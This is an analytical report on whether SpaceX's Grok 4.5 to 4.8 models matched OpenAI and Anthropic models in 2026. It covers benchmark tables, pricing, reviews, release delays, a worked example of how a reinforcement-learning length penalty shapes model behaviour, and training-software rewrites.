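Grok 4.5 won over some people who had dismissed earlier versions. In *Notes on Grok 4.5*, the software engineer Addy Osmani called it the first Grok he would describe as "frontier-adjacent". He found it fast and competitive at real programming, but it did poorly on scrambled Rubik's cube puzzles, and he noted weaker results on tests run under neutral conditions. He reserved it for quick, inexpensive work where mistakes matter less. He also wanted SpaceX to publish more about safety, because some users were refusing to adopt Grok over harmful content and the way the company was run.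 Another developer's review, *Grok 4.5*, called the model "top-tier-adjacent" and warned that SpaceX had chosen the benchmarks on its launch page.

Osmani also quoted a harsher view from a programmers' forum: "not the best at anything, and not the cheapest either". The claim about price is true, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost half as much for input and the same for output. Grok 4.5's price also doubled for requests longer than 200,000 tokens, which are common when an agent works on a large codebase.

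Reactions to Grok 4.6 were more divided. Latent Space's *SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 and Grok @Bot* (2026) called it arguably the second-best model in the world for knowledge work, and reported that Musk and the rival company Cognition had acknowledged this. Some programmers immediately made it their default for coding and finding bugs. In early votes on Code Arena, where people compare web pages built by different models, it ranked near GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.

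Theo disagreed about web pages. He thought Grok 4.6's designs looked dated and were visibly worse than those of Fable, Opus and Sol. When he asked for a 3D version of a simple fish game, he got a black screen, and the repaired version had left and right reversed. But the model did well in an existing codebase, where it carried out a sensible security audit, wrote a change of about 1,000 lines and built a second change on top of it. He found Grok 4.6 a little more intelligent than Grok 4.5 but less useful to him, because it had lost some of the speed and low cost that had made Grok attractive. He did not plan to keep using it.

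A month earlier, Theo had given Grok 4.5 much the same 3D task and thought it did better than Fable and GPT-5.6. SpaceX is unlikely to have made the model so much worse at 3D games in five weeks. A single trial proves little, since a reviewer who tries each task once or twice will see some failures and successes that are mostly luck. Theo's reports on long coding jobs deserve more weight, because each job involved many steps that could have gone wrong.

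### Had SpaceX nearly caught up?

The argument that Grok had come close rests on how quickly it caught up. Banks (2026), in *SpaceX is quietly assembling the whole AI stack*, points out that the last of the eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk left in March, and that by August the same unit had matched OpenAI on the index. Grok 4.6 came within one point of Fable 5 only 64 days after Fable 5's release.

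The harder tests support this reading better than the index does. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the gap to Fable 5 shrank from 18.4 points to 8.1 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and from 16 points to about 4 on DeepSWE. SpaceX did this in five weeks without pretraining a new model. Another improvement of that size would have brought Grok level with Fable 5 on both tests, although the last few points may well be harder to gain.

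The sceptics had evidence too. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* quoted John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, as saying, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic." The article noted that the leading labs were holding back more capable models, some of which they considered too sensitive to release. High index scores had also become more common: only two labs had a model above 50 in early June, but six did by mid-July. Kimi K3 was just behind Grok 4.6 in August, so SpaceX was one of several developers that had closed most of the gap.

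*Musk Loses The AI Race* (McIntyre, 2026) reached a much gloomier verdict based on adoption, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were among the 25 most popular apps in Apple's App Store and Grok was not. This is a fair point about SpaceX's business, but weak evidence of how capable Grok was. People choose an app partly out of habit, and businesses had other reasons to avoid Grok, including the investigations into sexualised images it had produced.

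The sceptics were right that the near tie on the index overstated Grok's relative capability, but the remaining gap was small by the standards of June.

### Why Fable's level was still ahead in September

Grok had not quite caught Fable 5 when Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra raised the target in early September. In August, Grok 4.6 had scored 1,753 on GDPval, 12 points ahead of Fable 5. In new GDPval ratings that Cursor published in September, Grok 4.6 scored 1,605 and Fable 5.1 scored 1,735. The scale had evidently changed, so only the gaps are worth comparing. Grok 4.6 was now 130 points behind, which means a judge should prefer its work to Fable 5.1's only about 32% of the time.

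GPT-6 Astra scored 1,542 in the same ratings, 63 points below Grok 4.6. So on this one test of professional work, Grok had passed GPT-6 before Musk predicted that SpaceX would reach GPT-6's level. But Astra's strength was in long computing tasks, where Grok 4.6 still trailed even Astra's predecessor, Sol.

Musk had also lowered his expectations. In August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" after training on a large collection of SpaceX's internal data. By mid-September he ranked it roughly level with Opus 5.0.

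The September forecast was not especially bold, judging by the index. Grok had come within a point of Fable 5 about two months after Fable 5's release, and the forecast gave SpaceX until 24 December, 112 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, to get that close again. But Grok 4.6 had still not matched Fable 5 on long computing tasks, so SpaceX had to close the old gap there as well as the new one.

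## How does Grok 4.7 rank against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models?

Grok 4.7 came close to Claude Fable 5.1 at office work but was far behind both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at long computing tasks. These results were still relevant on 6 December, when Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* page directed readers to Grok 4.7 as SpaceX's newer model.

### The release of 21 September

Grok 4.7 has 2.1 trillion parameters, by Musk's account, which is 40% more than Grok 4.6. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), it has a new base model, meaning the model that comes out of pretraining. It also went through a longer run of reinforcement learning than Grok 4.6, with more weight on problems that take many hours. SpaceX offers it for coding and knowledge work and kept Grok 4.6's prices of $2 and $6 per million tokens. The launch page compared it with three models:

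| Test | Kind of work | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | Long coding tasks | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Coding | 71.0% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (rating) | Long office projects | 1,657 | 1,546 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long computing tasks | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
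| Harvey LAB | Legal work | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on all seven tests. SpaceX ran most of the Grok 4.7 tests at the "xhigh" effort setting and the Grok 4.6 tests at "high", which could explain some of the improvement. But when Artificial Analysis ran Grok 4.6 at xhigh, it scored 17.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 1,538 on AA-Briefcase, slightly below SpaceX's figures for Grok 4.6. Most of the improvement on those two tests therefore came from the new model.

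Grok 4.7 clearly beat Fable 5.1 on electrical engineering and legal work. The two were nearly tied on DeepSWE and on AA-Briefcase, where Grok's 21-point deficit means a judge should prefer Grok's work 47% of the time. Grok lost on clinical reasoning and on CursorBench. The CursorBench loss is significant because SpaceX owns Cursor, which makes the test, and had a strong incentive to choose a test that suited Grok.

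Grok 4.7 trailed Fable 5.1 by the most on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the gap was 19.9 points, or about 13 of the 66 tasks. SpaceX listed Fable 5.1 at 57.9%, but OpenAI had published that score for GPT-6 Astra and put Fable 5.1 at 55.8%. SpaceX may have copied the wrong number. Grok 4.7 would still trail by about 18 points if Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

The table leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched 18 days earlier. SpaceX included Astra in a separate chart of GDPval, where Grok 4.7 scored 1,695. That is 153 points above Astra and 40 below Fable 5.1. With those gaps, a judge would be expected to prefer Grok's work to Astra's about 71% of the time and to Fable's about 44% of the time. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra completed 1.5 times as many tasks as Grok.

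Aside from capability, SpaceX said that Grok 4.7 had entirely new safeguards and was the strongest model it had tested at refusing harmful requests. The model let through 3.3% of the risky cybersecurity requests in HackerBench, the company's own test.

### Why Grok 4.7 came late

According to Axios, Musk said in mid-August that Grok 4.7 should arrive in three to four weeks, which meant between about 3 and 10 September. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* later gave a date of around 12 September, based on a Musk post saying the launch was ten days away. SpaceX released the model on 21 September, nine days after that date.

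Musk suggested that the reinforcement learning had penalised long answers too heavily, which made the model give up early on hard tasks and check its work poorly.

Developers have a good reason to penalise length. A model that earns a reward only for correct answers has no reason to stop writing, and every extra token costs money and time. A simple remedy is to subtract something for length:

*R* = *s* − *λL*

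Here *R* is the reward, *s* is 1 if the model solves the task and 0 if it fails, *L* is the length of the attempt in thousands of tokens, and *λ* is the penalty per thousand tokens. If the chance of success is *p*, the average reward is *p* − *λL*. A longer attempt raises the average reward only if each extra thousand tokens raises *p* by more than *λ*.

The invented figures below show how the choice of *λ* changes what the model learns to do.

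| What the model does | Tokens | Chance of success | Average reward, *λ* = 0.001 | Average reward, *λ* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task: gives up early | 5,000 | 2% | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| Hard task: keeps going | 100,000 | 40% | 0.300 | −0.100 |
| Ordinary task: does not check the answer | 20,000 | 80% | 0.780 | 0.700 |
| Ordinary task: checks the answer | 30,000 | 84% | 0.810 | 0.690 |

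In this example, once the penalty *λ* passes 0.004, the model gets more reward by giving up on hard tasks and skipping the check on ordinary ones than by persisting and checking. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever gets more reward, so the larger penalty produces both of the faults that Musk described. The change can be abrupt, and a developer may not notice it from the average score if most training tasks are easy.

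A developer can lower *λ*, or penalize length only when the model succeeds, so that *R* = *s*(1 − *λL*). With the second method and *λ* = 0.005, persisting with the hard task earns 0.200 on average, and giving up earns about 0.02. This method encourages checking less effectively, since checking earns 0.714 and skipping it earns 0.720.

SpaceX gave no reward formula in its announcement, so it is unclear which remedy the company used, if either. It did say that Grok 4.7 works longer on difficult tasks and checks its work more carefully, the two things that had gone wrong. Nine days is plausibly enough time for another round of reinforcement learning, but far too short to pretrain a model of this size again.

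Musk said before the launch that Grok 4.7 would use tokens more efficiently than Grok 4.6. But Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reported that when Artificial Analysis gave both models the same tasks, Grok 4.7 wrote roughly double the number of tokens that Grok 4.6 did. A weaker length penalty would explain this, but so would training on longer tasks.

### Independent results up to December

Artificial Analysis replaced its index with version 5 on 27 October. The table below gives results on version 5 and four individual tests. A dash means the comparison lacks a figure, though someone may have run the test.

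| Model | Date of index score | Index, version 5 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | HLE-Diamond | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 27 October | 50 at most | – | – | – | 38.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 6 December | 31 | 19.8% | 2.9% | 21.5% | 17.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 October | 57 | 42% | 63% | 64% | 57.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | – | – | 60% | 55.8% |
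| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 November | 65 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 October | 58 | 46% | 59% | 68% | – |

Most of the October scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026). Of the rest, SpaceX and OpenAI published the Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for Grok 4.7, Astra and Fable 5.1 in September, and TrustList reported the index score for Fable 5.2. Grok 4.6's score of 31 is from version 5.0.2 of the index, a minor revision that Artificial Analysis was using by 1 December.

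The comparison has no Grok 4.7 figures from Epoch AI's index, the human-vote leaderboards or METR's measurements of time horizons.

If Artificial Analysis had included Grok 4.7 in version 5 by October, the model scored at most 50, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held the first five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50. That is at least 7 points behind GPT-6 Astra, more than twice the 3-point margin in the definition of parity above.

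The real gap was probably larger. Putting Grok 4.6's published results into the index formula gives 30.9, which matches its official score of 31. Three of the nine results are also available for Grok 4.7: AA-Briefcase, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AA-Omniscience. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026), citing Artificial Analysis, reports that Grok 4.7 answered 47% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 29%. Replacing Grok 4.6's three results with Grok 4.7's raises the calculated index score to between 34 and 35.

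To come within 3 points of Astra, Grok 4.7 would have to beat Grok 4.6 by an average of about 32 percentage points on the other six tests. Among the tests scored in percentages in SpaceX's launch table, its largest improvement was 17.7 points and its average improvement was under 9. If it improved by that average on the other six tests, Grok 4.7 would score about 40 on the index, 17 points behind Astra. This is only an estimate, partly because it mixes SpaceX's results with those of Artificial Analysis.

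Fable 5.1's exact score on version 5 of the index is missing, although it was among the ten highest-scoring models in October. Grok 4.7 could conceivably have been level with it on the index. Even so, Grok 4.7 would not have reached parity, because it trailed Fable 5.1 by 18 to 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the definition of parity allows a gap of at most 7.

### What reviewers made of it

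The day after the launch, Cross concluded that SpaceX had built Grok 4.7 to run for hours, but that it failed more often than it succeeded on tests of long-running work. Cross based this on published scores, mainly 46.3% on CursorBench and 19.6% on Harvey LAB, and advised companies to expect about five attempts for every successful piece of legal work.

This is a fair warning against leaving the model unsupervised. It is weaker evidence of Grok's rank, because the rivals fail these tests too. Fable 5.1 scored only 51.8% on CursorBench and 6.7% on Harvey LAB, or about one success in 15 attempts. Cross's own figures also show Grok improving. Its 47% accuracy and 29% hallucination rate imply that Grok 4.7 gave a wrong answer to about 15% of all the questions in AA-Omniscience, while Grok 4.6 did so on about 21% of a slightly revised set. Grok 4.7 has thus reversed most of the rise in wrong answers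 that came with Grok 4.5, which was wrong on about 26%.

Digital Matters focused mainly on the model's running costs. It advised customers to budget by task rather than by token, because their bills would be higher even though the list prices had not changed. It also noted that Grok 4.7's prices double above 200,000 tokens, as Grok 4.5's did, although the model accepts up to 500,000.

Both reviews drew on published scores and prices. They are useful for checking SpaceX's claims against other figures, but they can't show how the model behaves over a week of real work, which Theo and Osmani tried to show in their reviews of earlier versions.

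### Did the gap grow after September?

The index seems to show Grok falling a long way behind during the autumn. Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August and 31 in December. Most of that apparent fall came from changes to the index, as a comparison with GPT-6 Astra shows:

| Index version | Grok 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 61.2 | Practically none |
| 5.0 and 5.0.2 | 31 | 57 | 26 points |

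Artificial Analysis replaced tests that the best models had nearly mastered with harder ones, while both models stayed the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) began on 4 September with version 4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which Grok 4.6 scores 93.5%. Version 5 then added Terminal-Bench-Science, where Grok 4.6 completes about 2 of the 70 research tasks and Astra about 44. That test has a weight of 15% and accounts for 9 of the 26 points.

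The 26-point gap therefore existed in early September, but the index used then could not measure it, so the September forecast was bolder than it appeared.

Grok 4.7 has fallen further behind the best public models since September, though its distance from the models Musk named, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, is unchanged because those are fixed versions. In September, Grok 4.7 trailed Astra by 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. By 27 October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the benchmark with 67% in Artificial Analysis' own run, 29 points above the score SpaceX published for Grok.

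Grok 4.7 also lost ground in office work, its best field. At its launch, it was 21 rating points behind Fable 5.1 on AA-Briefcase. In October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the test with 1,812 points, which put Grok 155 behind. With that gap, a judge would be expected to prefer Grok's work to Sonnet's about 29% of the time. Sonnet is a cheaper line than Opus, and Anthropic does not sell it as its most capable model.

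The highest score on version 5 of the index rose as well, from 58 for Opus 5.5 in October to 65 for Fable 5.2 in November. GPT-6.2 Astra followed a week later. Google had also overtaken SpaceX again, and Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* later put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top alongside Opus 5.5.

### Is Grok 4.7 good enough for less money?

SpaceX advertised Grok 4.7 as twice as fast as comparable models and half the price. The price claim was true of its list prices. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Fable 5.1 cost more. A fast version of Grok 4.7 produces output at twice the speed for twice the price.

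This argument is strongest for legal work. By Cross's figure, an attempt at the Harvey tasks uses 81,000 output tokens. At Grok's $6 per million, that costs about $0.49 per attempt, or about $2.50 per success at its 19.6% success rate. At Fable 5.1's $50 per million, an attempt of the same length would cost about $4 and each success about $60. The comparison leaves out input tokens and assumes that somebody can tell the good drafts from the bad ones. Even so, on this evidence Grok is the better choice for a law firm deciding between the two models.

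Grok 4.6 had looked like good value more generally. According to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, Grok scored 44 and Sonnet 5 scored 32 on what was apparently version 4.3 of the index, at almost the same cost per task ($1.86 for Grok and $1.79 for Sonnet 5).

Grok 4.7 gave up some of this advantage. Digital Matters reported that it cost 47% more per task than Grok 4.6 at the default setting, which works out at about $2.73, and $3.74 at its highest setting. By late October, the rivals had also become cheaper for the same results. On version 5 of the index, the comparison looked like this:

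| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 31 | $4.68 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 24 points higher than Grok 4.6 for about a quarter of the cost. Even Opus 5.5 at its lowest setting scored higher than Grok 4.6 at its highest, for about a fifth of the cost. Grok 4.6's figures are from version 5.0.2 and the others are from the original version 5. Grok 4.7 is a better model than Grok 4.6, but its cost on version 5 is missing. To match GPT-6.1 Sol on cost, it would have to be almost three-quarters cheaper per task than Grok 4.6, and on the earlier version it cost more than Grok 4.6.

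Grok's low list prices do not produce low bills on these tests because an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps at every turn, so it reads far more than it writes. Grok 4.6 read 4.55 billion tokens on the index and wrote 79.9 million. The writing cost about $480. The reading cost at least $2,275, which assumes SpaceX charged all of it at the discounted rate for text that its servers had recently processed. That rate is $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $0.20 for Sonnet 5. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) noted that SpaceX raised the rate from $0.30 when it launched Grok 4.6.

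The evidence on speed is also mixed. Grok 4.6 took 13.9 minutes per index task in December, a little longer than the median of 12.7 minutes for models in its price range. SpaceX says Grok 4.7 runs at the same speed as Grok 4.6. If Grok 4.7 writes twice as many tokens, a typical task will take longer unless the customer pays for the fast version.

With his remark about the toaster with Newton's mind, Musk argues more broadly for a cheaper model, on the grounds that intelligence far beyond what a task needs is wasted. He is right about tasks that both models can do nearly every time. A company that sorts invoices gains nothing from a model that can also do physics research, so it should buy whichever model sorts them most cheaply.

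The argument weakens when the cheaper model often fails. If failures are random and easy to detect, the average cost of a finished job is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. Grok 4.7 scores 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9%, so at those success rates Grok is cheaper if an attempt costs less than about two-thirds as much as one with Astra. But failures are often not random, and retrying doesn't help if Grok can't do the job at all.

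None of this affects whether Grok 4.7 is level with GPT-6 Astra or Fable. Musk forecast a model in their class, and he named them as examples of capability, since both cost several times as much per token as Grok. A lower price can be a good reason to choose a weaker model, but it doesn't make the model more capable.

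## What has SpaceX released since the forecast, and why is Grok 4.8 late?

Between 24 September and 6 December 2026, SpaceX's AI unit released a speech model, some features for developers and office users, and a rewritten and renamed version of Cursor, but no new general text model. The next text model, Grok 4.8, was still in beta testing on 6 December. Musk has blamed the delay partly on a rewrite of the software that trains and runs Grok.

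### Releases from 24 September to 6 December

The first five rows below come from SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026), the developer's log of changes to the API through which other companies' programs use Grok. The other rows come from press reports and *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 25 September | Developers can label their end users, so that SpaceX can trace a breach of its rules to one person |
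| 2 October | An older transcription model ends, and requests go to Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 |
| 14 October | Grok Voice 3.0, a model for spoken conversation, arrives at the same price as version 2.0 |
| 27 October | Developers can set how Grok handles sexual content, violence and profanity |
| 2 November | An older image model ends, and requests go to a cheaper setting of its successor |
| 19 November | An early coding model, grok-build-0.1, ends |
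| By 29 November | Grok Bot 1.3.0 arrives |
| 30 November | Cursor becomes Grok Build |

Grok Voice 3.0 is the only new model in the table, and it competes with other speech systems, not with GPT-6 Astra or Fable. The only change to the text models was that SpaceX removed grok-build-0.1, which it had offered in early access since May.

As of 24 November, Grok 4.7 was the latest text model SpaceXSI had added to the log. In *Grok 4.8*, Schock (2026), relaying the site TestingCatalog, still described it as the newest on 6 December. The log is unlikely to have missed a release, because SpaceX logged Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on the days they came out, though it could launch a model in its own apps without logging it.

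Big Hat Group also presented a price cut for agent tools and the general release of two speech services as news from late November. According to the log, the price cut came in November 2025 and the speech services in March and April 2026, long before the forecast.

In August, SpaceX launched Grok Bot, an AI agent that works on its own cloud computer and takes instructions by message. With version 1.3.0, one Bot in the office chat program Slack can hand a job to another and bring back the result. Other recent updates let the Bot join video meetings and connect to the accounting program QuickBooks. These features give Grok more tools, but they do not make the underlying model more capable. Grok Bot is relevant to this question mainly because SpaceX uses it to test Grok 4.8.

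The biggest launch was the new Grok Build. The Cursor desktop app took over the name of SpaceX's existing command-line tool for programmers, which became its companion (Faisal, 2026, *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*). Programmers who summon the agent by writing "@Cursor" had until 7 December to switch to "@Build". The app keeps the agent harness that made Cursor popular (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). A harness is the program around a model that gives it tools and feeds back the results.

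SpaceX said that the rewritten app was three to ten times faster and used less memory, but this doesn't measure Grok's intelligence. According to 凤凰网科技's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a small team used Grok Build's own agents to finish the rewrite in weeks instead of the months it had expected. That is impressive for the product but weaker evidence about Grok, because Grok Build also runs models from Anthropic and Google.

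### Grok 4.8 from September to December

On Monday 14 September, Musk said that Grok 4.8 would finish training that week and start reinforcement learning, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters, 19% more than Grok 4.7.

According to Schock, Musk said in early October that most requests to Grok Bot were simple and that an especially fast variant of Grok 4.8 handled them. It is unclear from Schock's wording whether this variant was already in use or only planned.

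The next substantial news came on 10 November, when EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that the model had entered reinforcement learning. Musk called it a major departure from Grok 4.7 and said that its evaluation scores were rising but that its current state did not impress him. SpaceX planned to give some Grok Bot users access later that week.

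Musk expected one or two weeks of polishing after this limited rollout. If the rollout began by Sunday 15 November, the polishing should have ended by 29 November. On that day, Big Hat Group reported that several variants were in beta testing and that SpaceX had not published a model name for developers, a price, benchmark results or a release date. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), published on the morning of 7 December in Beijing (late on 6 December in London), reported that several versions were still in beta.

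Grok 4.8 was therefore at least a week behind Musk's November schedule. It was also taking longer than the summer releases. Grok 4.6 came 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 came 40 days after Grok 4.6, but by 6 December, 76 days had passed since Grok 4.7.

The model's size explains only part of the delay. If the work per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 19% larger model turns a 40-day interval into 48 days. If SpaceX also trained it on 19% more data, the interval becomes 57 days, which would have put the release on 17 November. The calculation is crude because SpaceX works on several versions at once, but it leaves at least 19 days unexplained.

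A rumour put the release on 9 December. Schock traces it to a teaser image posted on X by someone who read the "9" in its corner as a date. SpaceX had confirmed nothing, and Schock found no independent source for the date. The "9" could also stand for something else, such as Grok 4.9. The rumour adds little, since Musk's own schedule already implied that a release could come at any time.

A release might also be hard to interpret because "Grok 4.8" covers more than one variant. SpaceX could release the fast variant first and keep the most capable one in testing. A benchmark score would then apply only to the variant it was measured on.

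### When did reinforcement learning begin?

In September, Musk said reinforcement learning would start that week. About eight weeks later, on 10 November, he reported that the model had entered it. The November statement deserves more trust because the September one was a prediction, but it shows only that reinforcement learning had started by 10 November.

Three sequences of events would fit both statements:

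- Pretraining ended in September as planned, but the next stages took longer and reinforcement learning started weeks late.
- Pretraining itself overran by several weeks.
- Reinforcement learning started in September, and SpaceX later stopped it and began again.

The delay between pretraining and reinforcement learning is the most likely of these, because it fits the two causes Musk gave. He said his team had extensively revised the dataset for supervised fine-tuning, which normally comes between those stages. He also said the team had replaced the software for reinforcement learning, which could not start until the new software worked.

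A restart is also possible. Reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model, so a developer who substantially changes the fine-tuning data may have to repeat everything after it. Musk's remarks do not rule this out, so the start date remains uncertain.

If reinforcement learning had not yet begun on 24 September, any early Grok 4.8 results Musk had seen came from a model that lacked the stage of training that matters most for long tasks. His September forecast would then have depended on a prediction of that stage's effect.

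### Musk's comparison with Opus 5.5

Also on 10 November, a user on X asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5. Musk answered "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in two or three months.

Musk had every commercial reason to give a more flattering answer, so his remark is good evidence that Grok 4.8 was behind Opus 5.5 at that point. It does not follow that Grok 4.8 was below the level in his September forecast. Opus 5.5 is a newer model than GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, and a model can be a little worse than Opus 5.5 and still count as level with Astra under the definition of parity above:

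| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Lowest score that counts as level with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | 58 | 57 | 54 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 59% | 63% | 56% |

Grok 4.8 would meet all three conditions if it scored 55 on the index, 52% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 57% on Terminal-Bench-Science. It would still be behind Opus 5.5 on the index and Terminal-Bench-Science.

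Grok 4.8 would fall between the two standards only if it scored between 54 and 57 on the index, though, and "not as good" could just as well mean 45. Musk praised Opus 5.5 and thought it would take Grok 5 to beat it, which suggests that he did not see the gap as tiny. His ranking of 14 September suggests the same, since he expected only a clear improvement from Grok 4.8 and thought Grok 4.9 might equal Astra or Fable.

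Grok 4.8 would also have to improve a great deal on Grok 4.7. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it would need about 13 points more than Grok 4.7's 38.0%. That is realistic, because Grok 4.7 scored almost 18 points higher than Grok 4.6. The index is harder, because Grok 4.8 would need to gain about 14 points over Grok 4.7, which probably scored near 40, about 9 points above Grok 4.6.

Musk was also describing an unfinished model. He said that its scores were still rising, and Grok had improved quickly in the summer. He gave no figures for Grok 4.8 and said that SpaceX was not optimising it for benchmarks. No independent results existed by 6 December. His remark makes parity with the September models less likely, but only tests of the finished model can show whether it matches them.

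### Replacing JAX and SGLang

Musk said that his AI team had replaced JAX and SGLang, two open-source software tools that many developers use, with systems written in C and C++.

JAX is Google software that does the mathematics of training. A programmer describes the model's calculations in Python, which is easy to write but slow to run. JAX computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error, translates the calculations into fast instructions for the chips, and divides the work among them.

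SGLang handles inference, which means running a model to produce answers. It processes many requests together to keep the chips in use, and stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess the same text for every request.

Reinforcement learning needs both kinds of software, in a loop:

1. The inference system has the current model attempt a set of tasks.
2. Automatic checks or other models score the attempts.
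3. The training system adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely.
4. The inference system loads the new parameters, and the next round begins.

This loop can be slow when the tasks are long. Suppose that one attempt takes 5 hours and the model needs 200 rounds, each of which has to wait for the one before. The run takes 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. Additional chips would allow more attempts in each round, but would not make any single attempt finish sooner. An inference system that ran 1.5 times as fast would cut the run to 28 days. (In practice, developers overlap the rounds to save time, and part of each attempt goes on waiting for other programs, which faster inference doesn't shorten.)

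SpaceX had already moved towards such long tasks with Grok 4.7, so it had a good technical reason to want faster software.

The switch can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. The inference system chooses each token with a certain probability, and the training system then recalculates that probability to decide how to adjust the model. The two results should agree, but different software rounds numbers differently. If the results typically differ by 0.1% per token, at random, the errors over an attempt of 100,000 tokens add up to about

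0.001 × √100,000 ≈ 0.32

on a logarithmic scale, so the probability of the whole attempt is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4. With a difference of 1% per token, the factor is about 24. Developers have ways to limit the damage, such as correcting each token separately. But a mistake of this kind doesn't crash the program. The model simply learns less well, and engineers may need weeks to find out why. Musk did not say that SpaceX had this problem, but it shows why new software for reinforcement learning needs long testing.

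The timing supports Musk's explanation. According to 新智元, the rewrite took six to eight months, also covered pretraining, and involved engineers who had worked on software for SpaceX's Starlink satellites and Starship rocket. SpaceX released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 during the rewrite. Grok 4.8 seems to be the first model to depend on the new software, so it was the most exposed to any problems with it.

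But Musk already knew about the rewrite when he made the forecast. He had mentioned the new C++ software ten days earlier. If the rewrite caused the delay, he underestimated how long the remaining work would take.

The rewrite could still save time in the long run. In the example above, faster software saves 14 days per run, so four runs would make up for a one-off delay of seven weeks. Musk expects later models to benefit gradually, 新智元 reports. Later gains would help his prediction that SpaceX would lead the field by about March 2027 more than his prediction about December.

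### The revised fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning examples teach a model habits, such as how long to reason, when to use a tool and how to present an answer. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whichever of the model's existing habits succeed. If the examples almost never include checking the work, the model will seldom check its work during reinforcement learning, so it will have few chances to learn that checking helps. Correcting the examples before reinforcement learning can prevent a lot of wasted training.

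This explanation alone accounts for less of the delay than the software does. SpaceX also renewed the fine-tuning examples for Grok 4.6, and that model still came out on a five-week cycle. xAI described those examples in August as covering several effort settings, subjects and kinds of agent software.

The work on Grok 4.8 may have been harder. Musk described the revisions as extensive, and Grok 4.7 had just shown a problem with how long it kept working on difficult tasks. SpaceX may have decided to correct that kind of behaviour earlier in training, although Musk blamed the reward for Grok 4.7's problem, not the training examples.

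A simpler explanation, compatible with both of Musk's, may be that Grok 4.8 wasn't good enough to release. By 10 November, Anthropic had just released Fable 5.2, and Musk himself was unimpressed with Grok 4.8. That would have given SpaceX reason to keep training the model even if its software worked perfectly.

### Did the lease to Anthropic slow Grok?

SpaceX rents part of Colossus and Colossus II, the data centres where it also develops Grok, to Anthropic. According to 新智元's report on a SpaceX filing with the SEC, the US securities regulator, the lease covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX cannot train Grok on those chips while Anthropic is using them, so the lease is an obvious possible reason for Grok 4.8's delay.

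The lease grew considerably during 2026:

| Terms made public | Most that Anthropic may pay | Monthly fee | Earliest date for notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | Nearly $45 billion | $1.25 billion | About August 2026 |
| Late September | $84.5 billion | – | – |
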